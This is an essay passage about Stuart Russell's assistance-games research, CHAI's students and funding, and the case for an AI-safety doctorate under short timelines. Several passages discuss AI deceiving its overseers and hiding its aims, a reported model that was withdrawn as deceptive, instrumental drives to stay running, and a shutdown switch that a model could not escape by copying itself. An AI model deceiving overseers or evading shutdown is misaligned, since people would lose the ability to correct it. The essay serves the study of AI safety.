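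No efficient algorithm can do better than the 63 per cent unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This is the kind of result Russell wanted, a simple protocol with a theorem attached, and its assumptions show what work remains. The human has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. The assistant observes the reward after each round, so it knows how well it did. Preferences may change, but their sequence is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits for cases where preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Those limits matter for Russell's social media example, in which he worries that the machine's earlier choices alter what people want.

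Some work near CHAI drops the attempt to infer goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues train a coding assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", her ability to bring about the changes she wants, and to step aside when an important decision comes up. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The aim is close to deference, but the method does not rely on a belief about what the user values.

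This is a small body of work, including experiments with 16 and 18 people. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves call assistance games "poorly studied" and describe the sequence that ends in RLHF as the dominant way to train general assistants. Companies apply that method to products with users all over the world. CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers on all subjects in the year to April 2023. Assistance games came first in that year's list of research areas, but none of the paper titles in the report cont​ains the phrase.

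### Teaching and opinion

The clearest sign of change in teaching would be a textbook that follows the revised model in its algorithms, not just its opening chapters. There is still little material for such a book, only a handful of theorems and one algorithm that works on a large problem, in a game. Courses on AI safety are weaker evidence that teaching has moved Russell's way, because a lecturer can fill one with RLHF and ways of testing language models without teaching assistance games.

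His influence is easier to see in workshop attendance and academic hiring. CHAI's annual workshop drew more than 200 participants in 2023, up from 150 in 2020, and "LLM alignment" was first on its list of subjects. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the off-switch paper, became an assistant professor at MIT, and other former CHAI researchers took posts at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon.

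Researchers' opinions have moved further than their knowledge of the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay running and gather resources. Russell's line about fetching the coffee is an example of this idea. The sample is small, but the result fits his suspicion in 2020 that most people at NeurIPS did not know the argument. It fits much less well with his prediction that people would claim to have always accepted the argument, since most of those surveyed had not heard of it.

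Russell has also helped build an institution outside the main AI conferences, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He was its first president, and it held its opening conference in Paris in February 2025. A separate association can bring in lawyers, officials and philosophers who would not attend NeurIPS. But it slightly conflicts with CHAI's wish to avoid a cloistered safety community, unless the people who go to Paris also keep publishing in mainstream AI venues.

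### Will researchers fix problems as they appear?

One objection is that none of this may matter much, because researchers will deal with dangerous behaviour when they see it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put to Russell a version of this from Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI, who later joined DeepMind. Shah expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to correct systems along the way, and expected researchers to fix the underlying causes of faults instead of patching a system and releasing it again. He also doubted that a machine would hide its aims until it was too powerful to stop, because a less capable machine would presumably try this too early and get caught, and researchers would learn from it.

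Russell took Shah to mean that the revised model would replace the standard one and that companies would adopt it. "I think it will happen," he said, but he did not think it would be easy. After the drug disasters of the nineteenth century, he said, it took a century to get a working system of approval. He thought a medium-sized disaster might speed things up, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power, but said Chernobyl also wiped out most of the industry for 25 years. His main answer was that people can notice a problem without fixing it. They had noticed what social media was doing, but companies had changed the metrics a little and kept the overall approach.

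Wiblin raised the harder problem that a system that stops showing signs of deception may have become either honest or better at deceiving. Russell agreed that nobody could tell which by looking at the system from outside. This is a serious difficulty for Shah's position, which depends on researchers knowing when they have fixed something.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave each man some support. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The company caught the problem and held the model back, as Shah would expect. But it had trained a deceptive model years after researchers began discussing the danger, and cancelling a release does not fix the cause.

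### Russell in October 2026

"I think it's about time," Russell told The Information about OpenAI's decision. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he still rejects the standard model for the same reason as in 2020. A fixed goal may be safe for a laboratory robot that can only drive to the lift and greet a visitor, because its designers can foresee nearly everything it might do. But a powerful system in the outside world has too many options for its designers to foresee.

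He also regrets the term "value alignment", which he says he first used in 2014. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what humans want and then leaving it to work, which he considers unattainable. He has therefore retreated less than the headline suggests, and in November he was still recommending systems that remain uncertain about their goals.

Russell now asks for more than machines that are uncertain of their objectives. Daily Baltic reports that in the same November interview he called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. Such a switch would not depend on the machine's uncertainty, which brings the proposal much closer to what Carey asked for in 2017.

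His position on regulation has hardened too. In 2020 he opposed halting the industry while researchers worked out how to build safe systems, but in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause. By October 2026 he was criticising a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and calling for mandatory state certification of models before they reach the market. He compared them to airliners, which cannot carry passengers until they have been tested at length and certified as safe. This extends the "FDA for algorithms" he already favoured, and it doesn't require anyone to adopt the revised model. But engineers understand how an airliner works, and Russell had agreed with Wiblin that no one can tell from outside whether a machine is deceiving them, so a certificate would have to rest on more than a model's behaviour in tests.

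## What does this imply for a university career in AI safety?

### What Russell advised

Russell's career advice near the end of the 80,000 Hours interview was mostly about governance. Wiblin listed CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI and asked whether applicants were overlooking any good teams. Russell named Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both for their work on AI governance. When Wiblin asked about doctoral supervisors in AI or governance, Russell again named only governance groups, including two at Cambridge, one at Stanford and one at Harvard. He may have thought the technical groups were already well known, but he never told listeners to take a technical doctorate.

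Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, less than four years after Russell recommended it. The centres at Georgetown, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard outlasted it. The institute's governance group had already become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many doctorates take longer than four years, so an applicant has reason to ask what would happen to her place if the centre closed.

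Russell wanted people in research and governance to take a proper AI course, write programs, and study the whole field instead of treating deep learning as all of AI. His examples of AI beyond deep learning were Google's self-driving car, which planned ahead much as a chess program does, and Google's store of facts, which he said helped to answer a third of all searches. These examples are dated, since such systems now rely far more on deep learning. But the advice still suits anyone who wants to develop the revised model, because recent work on assistance games draws on classical search, game theory and complexity theory as well as deep learning.

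Russell said the shortage in governance was "always people who understand AI", while plenty of people had degrees in international relations or political science. He also said AI researchers often know little about law or government. His model for closing both gaps was medicine, where many students learn some ethics and specialist programmes train bioethicists. He suggested starting with social media algorithms and asking how to test them for harm.

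Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, has roughly the training Russell described, with master's degrees in computer science and journalism. He works on recommendation systems and co-wrote a brief on them that came up in oral argument at the US Supreme Court.

### Where CHAI's students went

CHAI is the obvious test of what a university group can do with Russell's ideas. It had about 25 doctoral students in 2022. CHAI's *Our People* still listed 20 in 2026, though two of them started in 2019 and may have left. CHAI added eight graduate students in the 18 months to the end of 2021 but only two in the year to spring 2023. Only six of the 20 doctoral students listed in 2026 started between 2023 and 2025.

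Russell reported that six students finished between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, though one, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoctoral researcher. He reported four more in the year to April 2023.

| Researcher | First post after finishing | Latest post on CHAI's list, if different |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | DeepMind | |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, assistant professor | |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Cornell Tech, postdoc | Hortus AI, chief executive |
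| Vael Gates | Stanford, postdoc | FAR.AI, head of community |
| Thanard Kurutach | Cruise, a self-driving car company | |
| Karthika Mohan | Oregon State, assistant professor | |
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit he founded | |
| Michael Dennis | DeepMind | |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Berkeley, postdoc | |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Carnegie Mellon, professor | |

Six of the ten went first to universities, three to companies and one to a nonprofit. Gilbert and Gates have since left academia. The list is not fully up to date, because it still puts Kurutach at Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors ended in 2024.

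CHAI's alumni section covers a longer period and names 15 former doctoral students. Three are at universities, seven at companies and five at nonprofits. The three professors, Hadfield-Menell, Dorsa Sadigh and Jaime Fernández Fisac, had all started their doctorates by 2013, three years before CHAI existed. The section leaves out Bajcsy, who would be a fourth professor. Most of the students who left more recently went to companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, or to nonprofits that study and test AI systems.

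These numbers are too small to show how much CHAI has changed the field. Students who chose CHAI probably cared about safety already, and nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. A former student's job at DeepMind doesn't mean that DeepMind uses the revised model.

The list does show how influence could spread. Sam Toyer went from CHAI to OpenAI's model safety team. Erdem Bıyık studied under Sadigh at Stanford, did a postdoc with Russell and Anca Dragan, and then became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT before starting his own doctorate at CHAI in 2024. Professors can train people who then train others, but each step takes years.

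### Who pays

Almost all of CHAI's known philanthropic money has come from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a launch grant of $5.56 million over five years. The funder hoped that an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to move into safety and would establish the subject as part of mainstream machine learning. It had found that successful attempts to build a field very often included new academic centres.

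Russell thought CHAI could eventually spend about $7 million a year. The launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* puts the renewal at $11.96 million over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. By June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given more than $17.1 million and the two other listed donors about $0.9 million combined.

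CHAI does not have to please an AI company, but it depends heavily on one donor. That donor's five-year renewal dates from January 2021, so it was due to end around the start of 2026. Doctoral students can sometimes bring their own funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces one group of funded students, and a CHAI student who started in 2025 holds the same fellowship.

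### The case for a university

Doctoral students have done much of the work on the revised model. Hadfield-Menell was a student when he led the off-switch paper. Cassidy Laidlaw started at Berkeley in 2020 and was first author of the AssistanceZero paper five years later. Mark Bedaywi started in 2024 and co-wrote the 2026 algorithms paper. None of them had a product to release, and few companies would fund years of research on how an assistant should help build houses in Minecraft.

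A doctorate also opens up some jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review written largely around 2023, says the "vast majority" of people who lead safety research have one. Professors need one, and the review suggests that most junior posts in theoretical safety are probably in universities. It also notes that a lot of useful academic work, such as research on why models fail on unfamiliar inputs, isn't labelled as safety research. This suits Russell's aim of changing mainstream research, because a student can work on safety in an ordinary AI department.

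*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* is an essay by someone who started a doctorate in AI safety in Germany and quit. The former student still accepts that a doctorate gives people unusual freedom to try ideas, watch them fail and learn which ones are worth pursuing. The essay also argues that a safety organisation that turns one applicant down will usually hire someone else who cares about safety, but a university might give the place to someone with no interest in it. By that reasoning, a safety-minded student adds more to the field by joining an ordinary department than by taking one of the few jobs at a safety organisation.

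### Compute, access and speed

The same essay argues that universities are often a poor place to work on the most advanced models. Academics have little computing power and usually can't examine the inner workings of the best commercial models, let alone unreleased ones. The former student often dropped ideas for experiments because they seemed to need too much compute.

Philanthropy can narrow this gap a little. Open Philanthropy gave $1.13 million to build and run a computing cluster for CHAI, and gave Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley lab $2.59 million over three years to buy compute. Grants of this size pay for useful experiments but not for training a frontier model.

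How much limited compute matters depends on the project. The former student calls compute a "medium-sized deal", since academics can test ideas on small models, look for weaknesses in existing ones, build benchmarks or work on theory. Most work on assistance games has been of these kinds so far. But CHAI also wants to convince industry that the revised model works in real products, and a university group will struggle to do that without a company's help.

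Speed is a more general problem. Company researchers hear about safety failures as they happen and can put a solution straight into a product. The former student complains that academics often invent a problem, persuade themselves that it matters and spend years on it, and that most of their papers change nothing. Students may see their supervisor once a week and wait months to find out whether a project has worked. The essay also says that employers in AI safety care more about good work than degrees, and that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. These two exceptions show that a doctorate is not the only way into the field, though they don't contradict 80,000 Hours' observation about research leaders in general.

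Time may also be short. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in a May 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi (2026) that AI could automate its own research and development within a few years. A student might then finish her training just as the work she trained for disappears. But Todd does not conclude that everyone should take the fastest route. 80,000 Hours (2026) writes in another summary that people have to weigh the urgency of the risks against their career stage, because a new graduate has far less influence than a senior official.

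### A doctorate from 2027 to 2032

Suppose a student starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027, and everything she could contribute over the next 20 years is worth 10 units. If her thesis is useful straight away, perhaps because it provides better tests for models already on sale, 8 of those units might come during the degree and 2 in the 15 years after it. If she is mainly preparing to teach and run a research group, 2 might come during the degree and 8 afterwards. The numbers are invented, and the value builds up evenly within each period.

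The table shows how much she contributes before AI can do the work so well that she has nothing to add.

| AI takes over her work in | Most value during the degree | Most value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2029 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Autumn 2032 | 8 | 2 |
| Autumn 2047 | 10 | 10 |

Some forecasts are even shorter than the one in the first row. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's report *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. If he is right, it will probably exist by the end of 2027, a few months after she starts. Her work would not lose all its value immediately, so 2029 is a reasonable date for a short timeline.

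Russell told Wiblin in 2020 that he was "more conservative" than the typical AI researcher and thought human-level AI was a fair way off, a view closer to the last row. That view deserves less weight now, because he expected broad language abilities to emerge over the following ten years and ChatGPT appeared after only two.

Suppose the student gives 2029 a 65 per cent chance and 2047 the other 35 per cent. The thesis with early benefits is worth 0.65 × 3.2 + 0.35 × 10 = 5.6 units on average, and the one with later benefits is worth 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 10 = 4.0. To match the first, the second would have to be worth about 40 per cent more in total, which seems achievable for someone who becomes a professor and trains a dozen researchers. If the chance of 2029 is 90 per cent, the second has to be worth more than twice as much.

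This assumes that a year's work matters equally in both cases. It may matter more if powerful AI is close, because others have less time to do it. If work matters three times as much when the deadline is 2029, the slower path has to be worth nearly twice as much even at 65 per cent.

So short timelines are a better argument against a slow thesis than against doctorates in general. They are also a problem for Russell's own programme, because new algorithms, textbooks and generations of students have most of their effect later. A student who wants to work on assistance games can reduce the risk by choosing a project that gives a result in two years, like Bedaywi's, over one that takes five. She can also leave partway through. Before starting, the former student had planned to reassess the doctorate later, and says this made it easier to quit.

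### What papers will prove

AI is also changing what a student can show at the end of a doctorate. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Even with the limit, the conference's list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, compared with about 800 at the previous two editions.

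Hiring may change too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The limit would apply to nearly everything written by a student starting in 2027. If committees follow the advice, she will gain little from a fourth paper, and she will have to understand the three she picks.

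This could make doctoral training more valuable and a long list of papers less valuable. It may also complicate admissions. 80,000 Hours says that getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably requires a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, and AI now makes both easier to produce.

### What depends on the person

If Russell is right, people who want to develop the revised model have a reason to learn technical AI and publish where mainstream researchers will read their work, whether they work at a university or a company. A university suits someone who wants to teach or work on theory better than someone who wants to study the newest models from the inside.

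The other considerations are mostly about personal fit. The former student was unhappy and unproductive, and warns that doctorates harm many students' mental health. Pay is usually lower than in industry. But a doctorate may offer several years of stable employment to someone who would struggle to get a visa to work elsewhere. A reader who replied to the essay gave the opposite advice, that anyone who wants to do research should take a doctorate if they can, because it is the easiest source of research funding for people who don't already have one. Both agreed that it helps to work elsewhere first, since some students only want to stay in a familiar place.

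The choice of supervisor may matter more than the choice between a university and a company. The former student thinks companies generally give people more feedback, but that a great mentor matters more than either setting. A supervisor who dislikes a project can stop it, and some hire students for work that has already been decided. Someone who wants to work on assistance games therefore needs a supervisor who will allow it, and at most universities she may have to persuade one.
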